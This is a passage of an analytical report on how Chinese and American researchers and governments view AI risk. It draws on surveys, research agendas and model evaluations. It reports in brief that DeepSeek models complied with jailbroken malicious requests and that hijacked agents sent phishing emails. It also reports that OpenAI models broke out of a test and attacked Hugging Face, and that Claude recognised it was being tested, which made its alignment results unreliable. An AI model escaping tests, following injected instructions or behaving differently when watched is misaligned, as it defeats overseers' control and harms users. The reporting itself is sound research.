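| Importance of reducing risks from US-China competition | 1.90 (39) | 2.26 (17) |
| Trust in the US government | 1.08 (23) | 1.00 (19) |
| Trust in the Chinese government | 0.14 (27) | 1.30 (14) |
| Trust in an intergovernmental research organisation | 2.13 (25) | 2.09 (12) |

In an often-cited result, researchers with Chinese first degrees rated the importance of US-China competition at 2.26, those with American degrees at 1.90 and those with European degrees at 1.59. The difference between the Chinese and American figures is not statistically significant, and the Chinese figure comes from only 17 people. Respondents as a whole rated competition the least important of the 13 issues, at 1.77. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the question's wording partly explains the low rating, since a researcher may believe the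 risk is real but doubt that companies and governments can manage it. The American public rated the same issue at 2.52 in a 2018 poll, so American-trained researchers were closer to their Chinese-trained colleagues than to the public.

The item closest to loss of control is about alignment with human values, and the Chinese-trained group rated it higher. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the groups differ by more than chance would normally produce on only one of the 13 issues, fairness in criminal justice. One such result is unsurprising in 13 comparisons. But with groups this small, real differences could easily go undetected, so the figures are better evidence against a large difference than for close agreement.

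The survey also asked whether AI safety research should have a higher priority, and 68 per cent of respondents said it should. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between people with American and Asian first degrees after allowing for gender, workplace and other factors. Their definition of safety was broad and included making systems robust and easier for humans to interpret, so someone who has never thought about extinction could easily agree.

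The two groups differ in how much they trust the Chinese government. Chinese-trained researchers rated it 1.30, close to their rating of the American government, while American-trained researchers gave the Chinese government 0.14, or almost no trust. Both groups preferred an intergovernmental research organisation to either government. This difference matters for joint action because two scientists who fear the same accident may still disagree about whether to let Chinese officials see the results of a safety test.

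American-trained and Chinese-trained researchers also differed somewhat on work for the state. Zhang and colleagues asked about research for the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the country where each respondent worked, on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Both groups opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, with averages of −1.24 for American-trained and −0.89 for Chinese-trained researchers. On surveillance tools, the American-trained average was −0.34 and the Chinese-trained average was 0.21. Most of the Chinese-trained respondents were presumably thinking of the agencies of a country other than China, so their average does not indicate support for Chinese surveillance.

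The whole comparison groups researchers by first degree, which shows only where they were at about the age of 20. Researchers who left China and built careers in California or London may have left partly because of their views, and may since have adopted those of their new colleagues. The survey also predates ChatGPT by three years. For both reasons, it can't show what people at Chinese universities and companies think in 2026.

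### Students in Beijing

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled people in China, although they were students rather than researchers. The poll collected 1,028 valid responses from Tsinghua and Peking universities between 18 and 20 April 2024, through online message boards that only current students can use. Both universities train many of China's leading AI scientists.

Eighty per cent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. While 17.3 per cent were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, 63.7 per cent were not. They ranked misaligned AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

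American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them almost the same question in 2023, so the ranking is not unique to China. American answers about the level of risk vary a lot with the wording. In a YouGov poll that Corvino and Li cite, 44 per cent of American adults thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction, but Rethink Priorities got lower figures when it asked about the next 10 or 50 years. The students' answers varied too. When they ranked only the risks that AI poses, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

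A majority of the students (60.7 per cent) disagreed with the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 25.7 per cent agreed with it. This result best fits the usual claim about scientists and politics, but respondents gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that some may have given socially acceptable answers. The most political questions in the survey were about cooperation and about regulation by the Chinese government, which 85.3 per cent supported, and on both the majority agreed with Beijing's position. Respondents had less reason to be cautious when asked about the likelihood of extinction, because no answer was obviously safe.

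American voters also supported some cooperation with China. In a 2023 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American group, 59 per cent favoured an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare. In another of its polls, 71 per cent disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. These views are compatible, because a voter can want a rule that binds both countries and still want the United States to stay ahead.

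The students' answers on a pause show that prominent signatories can hold very different views from the people around them. Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, both signed the March 2023 letter that called for a six-month halt to the largest AI experiments. Among the students, 35.2 per cent supported such a pause and 43.3 per cent opposed it. Zeng's Center for Long-term AI found even less support in a separate Chinese survey. According to Corvino and Li, 27.4 per cent of respondents wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 and 5.7 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models, so at most about a third supported either pause. In American polls of the general public, 51 to 61 per cent supported a pause.

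In the survey by Zeng's centre, 90.8 per cent of respondents wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, so opposition to a pause did not mean opposition to rules. The Chinese respondents in these surveys mostly wanted developers to continue under state supervision, whereas a few of China's best-known scientists have signed appeals for them to stop.

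### Disagreement among Chinese scientists

Chinese scientists' speeches and papers show more of their reasoning than a survey can. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article in an English-language newsletter, examines the published views of three senior figures. Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that does much of China's research on dangerous capabilities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua helped found the field in China in 1978. All three warn about advanced AI, but their accounts of the danger and the remedy are hard to reconcile.

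Huang has been writing about machines that surpass the human brain since 2015. In an article that year, he hoped that humanity would merge into the further evolution of a "superbrain", but admitted that he might be too optimistic. He has tended to expect artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do anything a human can, in about 2045. Although he signed the pause letter, he later argued that researchers should speed up defences rather than slow down capabilities. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development. According to Logogram, his own academy has produced little safety research.

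Zhou thinks safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of one against the other would then be a line at 45 degrees. In the plan he and his colleagues published, developers first give a model basic training to roughly follow human wishes, then add methods for inspecting and correcting it, and finally add ways for it to reflect on its own actions and values. Logogram finds the plan closer to a list of research areas than to a worked-out method, and doubts that the laboratory trained its main "safe by design" model much differently from an ordinary one.

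Zhang Bo is less hopeful that intelligence and control can grow together. He has said that machines can't become intelligent if they must obey humans completely, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right, Zhou's 45-degree line may be impossible to follow beyond some point. Zhang Bo also blames present technology for the danger. He said in 2022 that researchers once expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He proposes a new generation of AI that combines today's learning from data with the explicit knowledge of older systems. He is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the flaws of current AI.

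In 2022 Zhang Bo also dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons, but the Beijing red lines covered it two years later. Changes in the technology probably explain some of the difference, but it also shows that the dangers senior Chinese scientists recognize have varied.

Differences in vocabulary make it even harder to compare Chinese researchers with American ones. Zhang Bo warns of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and a 2021 paper by Huang and six colleagues lists uncontrollable consciousness as a source of risk. Logogram thinks Zhang Bo probably means a system that has long-term goals, understands its own situation and can plan, which is close to what many Western safety researchers fear. An American reader might instead take "consciousness" to mean feelings. Logogram finds the 2021 paper confused because it seems to use "consciousness" both for an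 ability that AI should acquire and for a danger.

Logogram says that prominent Chinese experts rarely contradict Communist Party guidelines in public, and that some repeat messages from above. They can speak more freely where the leadership has not settled its view. The article argues that their warnings about AI are not a performance for foreigners, since most of the speeches it cites were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad. Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo also disagree openly, which suggests that nobody gave them a common text.

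### Is self-improving AI a distant prospect?

The strongest objection to the idea of shared fears concerns AI systems that build better AI systems. Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, argues in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that American companies are intensely focused on this process and fear that it could soon escape human control. Chinese companies work on it too, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe that AI improvement is still a long way from taking off. Chan concludes that China worries less about extinction and has little reason to accept a slowdown. He makes the same argument about Chinese policymakers, whose priorities are a separate matter from what researchers believe.

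Chan cites no survey, but some evidence from researchers supports him. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. In an intelligence explosion, AI designs better AI, faster each time, until it no longer needs human help. One participant, a professor from China, said that people on the Chinese social network Weibo either do not believe in an intelligence explosion or think it is years away. The professor added that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and mainly want to make money.

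This is one professor's report of other people's opinions, which the professor does not seem to share. Elsewhere in the interviews, the professor expected companies to remove humans from AI research once humans became the bottleneck, and feared that researchers would become irrelevant. Field and colleagues call their international comparison speculative. Huang's forecast of 2045 also fits Chan's account, as does another survey by Zeng's centre, of Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields. In that survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought "strong AI" (human-level systems and anything beyond them) was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050.

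Doubts of this kind are common outside China too. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, of whom 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of self-improving AI. But opinion divided mainly between companies and universities. Staff at leading AI companies said they discussed such scenarios regularly and that their superiors encouraged it, whereas academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. One participant said that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked being treated as a crackpot. The study counts xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the leading companies, none of which is Chinese. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods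 was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Chan may therefore have found a difference between American AI companies and almost everyone else, rather than between the two countries' researchers. Participants were also divided on whether any red line for automated research, like the Beijing one on self-improvement, would work. Some thought a precise threshold would miss the real danger and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. An employee of a leading company called verification "a nightmare". Many preferred rules requiring developers to report what their systems can do. The sample is small and far from random, since 25 of 182 people agreed to take part and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

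Someone can believe that self-improving AI is distant and still fear losing control of AI. In 2022, Zhang Bo considered machine intelligence primitive but thought control was already failing. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and employees of other Chinese AI companies have signed IDAIS statements. Those signatures weaken Chan's contrast between worried American founders and unworried Chinese ones, though they don't show that any Chinese founder expects disaster soon. Chan himself reports growing attention in China to AI systems that escape human control.

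The objection is strongest on urgency. Two researchers can agree that a self-improving system would be dangerous, but if one expects it in 2028 and the other in 2045, they will probably disagree about whether to slow down now. This could explain the low support for a pause in both Chinese surveys, but optimism about AI would explain it equally well. A survey of technical staff at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot could distinguish between the two explanations. It would need to be a new survey, because all the surveys and interviews described here took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Chinese state media covered that attack widely, according to Chan, and it may have changed some people's views about how far away the danger is.

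## Do the two communities work on the same safety problems, and do they work together?

Researchers who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still study it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which people acknowledge shared views or goals and then pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Chinese and American safety researchers coordinate a fair amount, mostly by writing research agendas together. There is less evidence that they collaborate. Tests of Chinese models by American and British evaluators suggest that company practice differs more than the agendas do.

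### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of technical research topics that came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025. A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft. Three members worked in the United States (Russell, Tegmark and Dawn Song), two at Tsinghua (Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang), two in Montreal and one in Singapore. They drew on the first International AI Safety Report and on earlier lists of priorities, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the American standards agency NIST. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented, in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text over several rounds.

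Being listed as a contributor is weaker evidence of agreement than signing an IDAIS statement, because contributors could object but did not necessarily accept every line. They took part as individuals and did not speak for their employers.

The document divides research into three areas:

- Risk assessment asks how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and "uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. It also includes secure ways for outsiders to test a model without getting hold of its parameters, and without the developer knowing exactly which tests they run.
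- Development covers methods for building a system that behaves as intended. Researchers have to specify the behaviour they want, design a system that meets the specification, and verify that it does.
- Control covers what happens after release, when people monitor a system and intervene if it misbehaves. In the 2025 text this area also includes tracking AI systems across the wider economy and helping society to adapt.

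The Consensus excludes research on AI policy, which makes agreement easier. Scientists in Beijing and Boston can both want better tests for cyberattack skills without agreeing on who should see the results or how governments should respond. They don't have to agree on the odds of disaster either. Song and colleagues report that experts disagree about loss of control: some find it implausible within the next several years, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but take it seriously because the harm could be severe. The Consensus treats this disagreement as a reason for more research.

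Participation changed considerably between the first meeting and the second, held on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists the contributors to the revised version. The table compares that list with the one for the original version, using the affiliations given in each.

| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
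|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members at Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Committee members at American institutions | 3 of 8 | 4 of 14 |
| Chinese companies with a contributor | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Leading American AI companies with a contributor | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
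| US federal agencies with a contributor | None | None |

In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI. In 2026 they also included staff from five companies and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The 2025 writing team had nobody from a Chinese institution, but in 2026 Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI became one of the three lead writers.

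DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers whose models American government testers have examined, are missing from the list in both years. No US federal agency appears in either year, although the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes had people at both meetings. Taking part is also a poor measure of how much safety research an institution does. The Beijing Academy had a contributor in 2025, although it has produced little such research.

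The 2026 text moves societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse, out of the control area and into a new fourth area. The growing number of incidents had convinced the drafters that prevention alone would not be enough. Their main priorities include misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and systems that resist oversight. By the estimates they cite, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to 12 months. Users can remove most of the safeguards that developers add to open-weight models. The drafters consider careful filtering of training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release, and the London IDAIS signatories chose the same remedy for biological risk.

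Bengio and colleagues add a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it, and describes the relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. The report is more specific than the main agenda because it deals with how companies should run products they already sell. The drafters acknowledge that the evidence is much better for some principles than for others, and that it is weakest on groups of agents that interact.

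### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. In the second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February, the risks of general-purpose AI fall into three classes:

- Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
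- Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks are the effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

The 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most advanced systems. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered. It treats AI-generated content mainly as a tool for fraud, abuse and manipulation, so its scope is narrower than AI safety as Chinese officials use the term.

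American institutions contributed far more people than Chinese ones. At least ten of the 33 writers and nine of the 24 senior advisers listed a US affiliation. China had one writer, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, and two senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The companies that reviewed drafts included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. The report is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese researchers' views than the Singapore Consensus, which had several times as many Chinese contributors.

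The two governments took opposite positions on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which lists China but not the United States among the 29 countries that nominated someone to its expert panel. In July 2025, the British government's list of panel members still included both countries. China's nominee was Zeng Yi, and the American nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. Bengio has confirmed that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether Washington objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements in general.

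Researchers in the United States helped write a report that their own government would not back, while Beijing kept a nominee on the panel, which partly fits the usual claim about scientists and politics. But backing the report was a small commitment, because the panel gives only technical feedback and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. So neither China's place on the panel nor the American withdrawal shows whether that country's government accepts the findings.

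A separate United Nations scientific panel on AI began its three-year term in February 2026. Two of its 40 members come from China and two from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

Bengio, Russell, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Ng have all worked on both the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, as have two of the main drafters, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann. The Consensus also draws heavily on the report and describes itself as a complement to it, so disagreement between the two would be surprising.

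### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is a better test of collaboration, because people who publish together have at least shared some work. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American researchers' AI safety papers, and has kept that position. But a large majority of those papers had no foreign co-author.

The data leave out 2023 and 2024 because the records for those years were incomplete, so they end before the first IDAIS meeting and most of the recent growth in safety research. A paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain counts once for each foreign country, so adding up the countries' shares would overstate how many papers were international.

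The dataset's definition of a safety paper matters even more. Bucknall and colleagues took the counts from an outside source and do not explain how it separated safety papers from the rest. A broad definition could include most work on making image recognition more robust, which many engineers would regard as ordinary quality control, while a narrow one might include only research on loss of control or dangerous abilities. China could rank first under the broad definition and much lower under the narrow one.

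China's rank also needs comparing with collaboration in AI research as a whole. Chinese and American researchers work together on AI more than those of any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China would therefore probably be the leading partner in many branches of the field, whether or not scientists felt a special need to cooperate on safety. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 per cent of all American AI papers had a Chinese co-author but only 6 per cent of American safety papers did. China could still rank first in both, although collaboration would be half as common on safety. The reverse figures would support the idea that safety brings the two communities together. Since China could rank first in either case, testing that idea requires comparing the shares.

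Purely American papers are the large majority, but this may simply reflect the size of the American field, since its many universities and companies give researchers plenty of potential colleagues at home. It would indicate a particular reluctance to collaborate on safety only if the share were clearly higher than for other AI papers.

Counting co-authorship by affiliation also misses part of the relationship. Papers that a Chinese scientist at Berkeley writes with an American colleague there are not counted as collaboration with China, but they would be if the scientist moved to Tsinghua. A fall in the figures could mean that researchers had changed countries or that they had stopped working together.

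Chinese and American researchers have long worked together on AI capabilities. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues cite the laboratory as an example of how American investment in China helped to advance AI worldwide. Anyone who wants to stop joint safety research because it might strengthen a rival has to explain why this older and more commercially useful exchange went on for so long. Sceptics might reply that governments did not yet see AI as a strategic technology, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that safeguards which once seemed adequate may no longer be enough.

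### Which topics rivals can safely share

The Singapore Consensus argues that much safety research is an "area of mutual interest", meaning work that developers can share with little disadvantage to themselves. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information about aviation safety. AI fits this comparison less well because the same knowledge can make a system both safer and more powerful. For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers may make it refuse more harmful requests and also make it a better product.

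Bucknall and colleagues therefore assess four kinds of research for four dangers. Joint work could advance the most powerful AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities, or help a rival catch up. It could also reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

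| Area | Example | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Checks a claim without improving the model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Writes down what both sides already know | A state or company shapes the standard to suit itself |
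| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or a shared computing cluster | General testing software need not reveal secrets | A partner tampers with the system or uses its computing power for something harmful |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for dangerous abilities | Measures a model and does not directly improve it | Methods for getting the best performance out of a model may strengthen a rival's systems, and some tests reveal security secrets |

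Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas to start with, but they do not rule out the other two. Their conclusions depend on the details. Two laboratories could probably test whether a model gives biased or false answers without revealing anything sensitive, but testing whether it can break into critical infrastructure might require one side to describe that infrastructure to the other.

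Cyberattacks and biological weapons are near the top of the agenda that scientists from both countries support, but joint tests in these fields carry some of the greatest risks. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent raised before the Shenzhen summit falls under evaluations, one of the two harder areas. An agreed definition of an incident should be much easier, and officials could use it immediately in the channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026.

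Rivals have kept joint work narrow before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These early locks were simple enough to explain without disclosing anything important about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries may photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A similar arrangement for AI might let an inspector confirm the amount of computing power in a data centre and nothing else. The tools for this are at an early stage, and any hardware would have to resist physical tampering.

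These verdicts come from discussion and examples, and nobody has tested them in a joint project. The paper has 22 authors, none of them at a Chinese institution, so it is mostly a Western assessment of what is safe to share with a rival. Chinese security officials might rank the topics differently. For instance, they could object most to verification if they thought foreign inspectors would use it to map China's supply of advanced chips. The paper also does not assess how much each kind of cooperation would help, so the safest topic to share could be one that reduces the danger very little.

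Nor does technical safety guarantee that researchers may lawfully work together, since American rules restrict dealings with some Chinese institutions whatever the topic.

### How the companies' practices differ

What companies do when they release a model can differ from what research agendas prioritize, even when nobody disputes the science. In the 2026 Singapore text, Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they want developers to have stronger incentives to use those methods.

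Companies in both countries have made safety commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies worldwide that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which explain how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. In China, 17 companies signed a common set of voluntary commitments that CAICT released in 2024. A company's own framework can specify what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, which is harder to do in a pledge shared by 17 firms. Both kinds of commitment depend largely on companies choosing to follow them.

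Test results are more informative than promises, but the best-known ones come from an interested party, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST in the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

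Two of the findings concern safety in the sense of preventing serious harm. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

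The 2026 Singapore text, which people from several Chinese companies helped to write, includes defences against this kind of hijacking as one of its research priorities. The participants therefore agree that hijacking is a danger, even though DeepSeek's product handled it much worse than its American competitors did in 2025. DeepSeek is not on the list of contributors, and its results can't represent all Chinese developers because the test covered no other Chinese company.

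Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The report called Chinese models "adversary AI", as the South China Morning Post noted in *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). President Trump had used his AI Action Plan to tell CAISI, whose job also includes helping American industry, to evaluate Chinese models. Some of the benchmarks were private, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. These are good reasons to want a replication, but a gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too wide to dismiss as presentation.

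CAISI also measured things that have little to do with serious harm, such as price and popularity. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A later evaluation (CAISI, 2025) used more questions and scored each model by how often it agreed with party talking points. Beijing treats political content as part of AI safety, and CAISI, an American agency, assessed political content alongside security flaws. The two governments want opposite things from the models, but both consider what chatbots say about politics a national concern.

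Chinese models are also somewhat less capable, which affects how much harm their weaker safeguards can allow. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare for abilities that American models already have, but it doesn't strengthen the safeguards on Chinese models once they gain those abilities too.

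Researchers outside government reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K2.5, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. In April 2026 a group with members from Brown University, the research centre Constellation and the Anthropic Fellows Program published an evaluation comparing it with GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. As quoted in Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they found that Kimi's dual-use abilities, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, were similar to those of the two American models, but that it refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

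This evaluation has some credibility because its authors did not work for the Commerce Department, although some had links to a programme run by Anthropic, whose model was in the comparison. The finding also suggests that the difference in safeguards persisted after DeepSeek's 2025 models and was not limited to one company, but two companies are a small part of China's industry.

Refusals are an imperfect measure of safety, especially for open-weight models like Kimi K2.5, which users could retrain to refuse less. For these models, it may matter more whether the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, which refusal counts don't measure. Refusal counts are more useful for closed models, because the company controls the system and can watch how people use it.

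American companies' better scores don't prove that their systems are safe either. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model to carry out a largely automated set of cyberattacks. When the testing organisation Apollo Research later examined Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Bengio and colleagues cite both cases. A model from any country that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in use.

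The gap between Chinese and American products is therefore better evidence of companies' choices than of what researchers in the two countries believe. Building strong safeguards takes staff and computing power, and users may prefer a model that refuses less. Neither pressure depends on relations between the two governments. If Chinese developers can already adopt published methods but don't, better relations alone would not change their products.

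Some of the closest international work on Chinese models is between two allied governments, the US and the UK. In July 2026, their testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model came out on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July.

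## How much do the two governments' written policies on AI risk overlap?

The two governments' policy documents overlap more on which AI risks exist than on how to manage them. Researchers found this pattern in documents available in early 2024, and newer documents mostly fit it. American officials used to write much more than Chinese officials about biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but Chinese drafters now give these dangers more space than the White House did in its two AI security directives of June 2026.

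### How researchers graded 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. Bilingual researchers read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, most of them from 2023 or later. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its audience at home. The study is therefore a better guide to policy than a joint declaration, which a government may sign mainly for diplomatic reasons.

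The team adapted AGORA, a scheme from Georgetown University that sorts AI policy documents by the risks they cover and the remedies they propose. AGORA labels whole documents, but Siddiqui and colleagues labelled individual passages and added some categories of their own, such as dangerous capabilities. They collected 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the authors then separately graded how far the two countries' passages on each topic overlapped, and discussed any disagreements until they had settled them. They used three grades:

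- Strong: most or all of the material shows that the two sides understand the topic in the same way.
- Moderate: the two sides' understanding overlaps, but with important differences.
- Weak: most of the evidence points to different understandings or different emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
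| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; systems that are hard to interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; external audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilot projects and testbeds |

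Seven of the eight risks received at least a moderate grade for overlap, compared with eight of the 13 ways of governing AI. The two risks with strong overlap are close to ordinary concerns about product quality, since almost any government wants AI systems to work reliably and users to know what they are dealing with.

The grades depend on judgement. Siddiqui and colleagues did not measure how often separate coders agreed, so it is hard to know whether another team would have graded the same passages the same way. Siddiqui worked for the Safe AI Forum, which supports the IDAIS meetings, and the paper's purpose was to find promising topics for dialogue. A team looking for reasons to doubt cooperation might have graded more harshly.

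### From a passage to a grade

One of the graded categories, dangerous capabilities, covers abilities that could pose large-scale threats to national security, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication.

The main American text on chemical and biological weapons was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its drafters considered how much more an AI system helps someone develop a weapon than the internet already does, and weighed that against its benefits for defence. The team found a 2024 Chinese standard from TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, that mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons. The committee removed the reference in a later draft. The team also found a set of safety tests from CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, in which hazardous chemicals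 were one of more than 20 items. CAICT classed them as "content security", along with gambling and pornography.

Siddiqui and colleagues considered the overlap on these weapons "quite strong", which seems generous because the committee had deleted one of the main Chinese passages. They found less agreement on the rest of the category. Both sides mentioned AI that helps with hacking or malware, but the Chinese side paid little attention to persuasion, and Americans discussed autonomy and self-replication far more. They gave the category as a whole a moderate grade.

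Testing for forbidden content and testing for added risk can give opposite results for the same model. A chatbot that recites facts about a toxic gas from any chemistry textbook may fail a test for forbidden content, although the user has gained no new ability. If the chatbot instead helps a user fix a dangerous production process described in neutral terms, it may pass that test but fail a test for added risk.

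### Company documents and shared words

The study partly compares what the American government wrote with what Chinese companies wrote, because its sample mixes government and company sources in different proportions for each country. By the team's count, 161 of the 189 American passages (85 per cent) came from the executive branch. Only 82 of the 241 Chinese passages (34 per cent) came from party and state bodies, while 115 came from companies.

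Siddiqui and colleagues defend the choice by saying that companies help write standards and show how firms apply regulations. The choice is reasonable for a study of possible topics for dialogue, but it weakens the results as a comparison of governments. For example, they cite Tencent and Zhipu as well as CAICT for the strong grade on using AI to improve safety. Part of the Chinese evidence on bringing interested parties together comes from draft laws that legal scholars wrote and the state has not adopted.

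In 2024 both countries had a form of registration, which received a moderate grade. The American system was aimed at powerful models, while the Chinese one was aimed at services that could influence many people. American developers had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. In China, companies had to file their algorithms with the internet regulator if their services could mobilise the public.

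The two sides also understood external audits differently. American companies had promised independent testing as a check on their own work, but an Alibaba white paper suggested that providers use a neutral outside organisation if they could not do the evaluation themselves. Both governments said they wanted international cooperation on AI, but in such broad terms that Siddiqui and colleagues could not tell whether the governments' positions overlapped.

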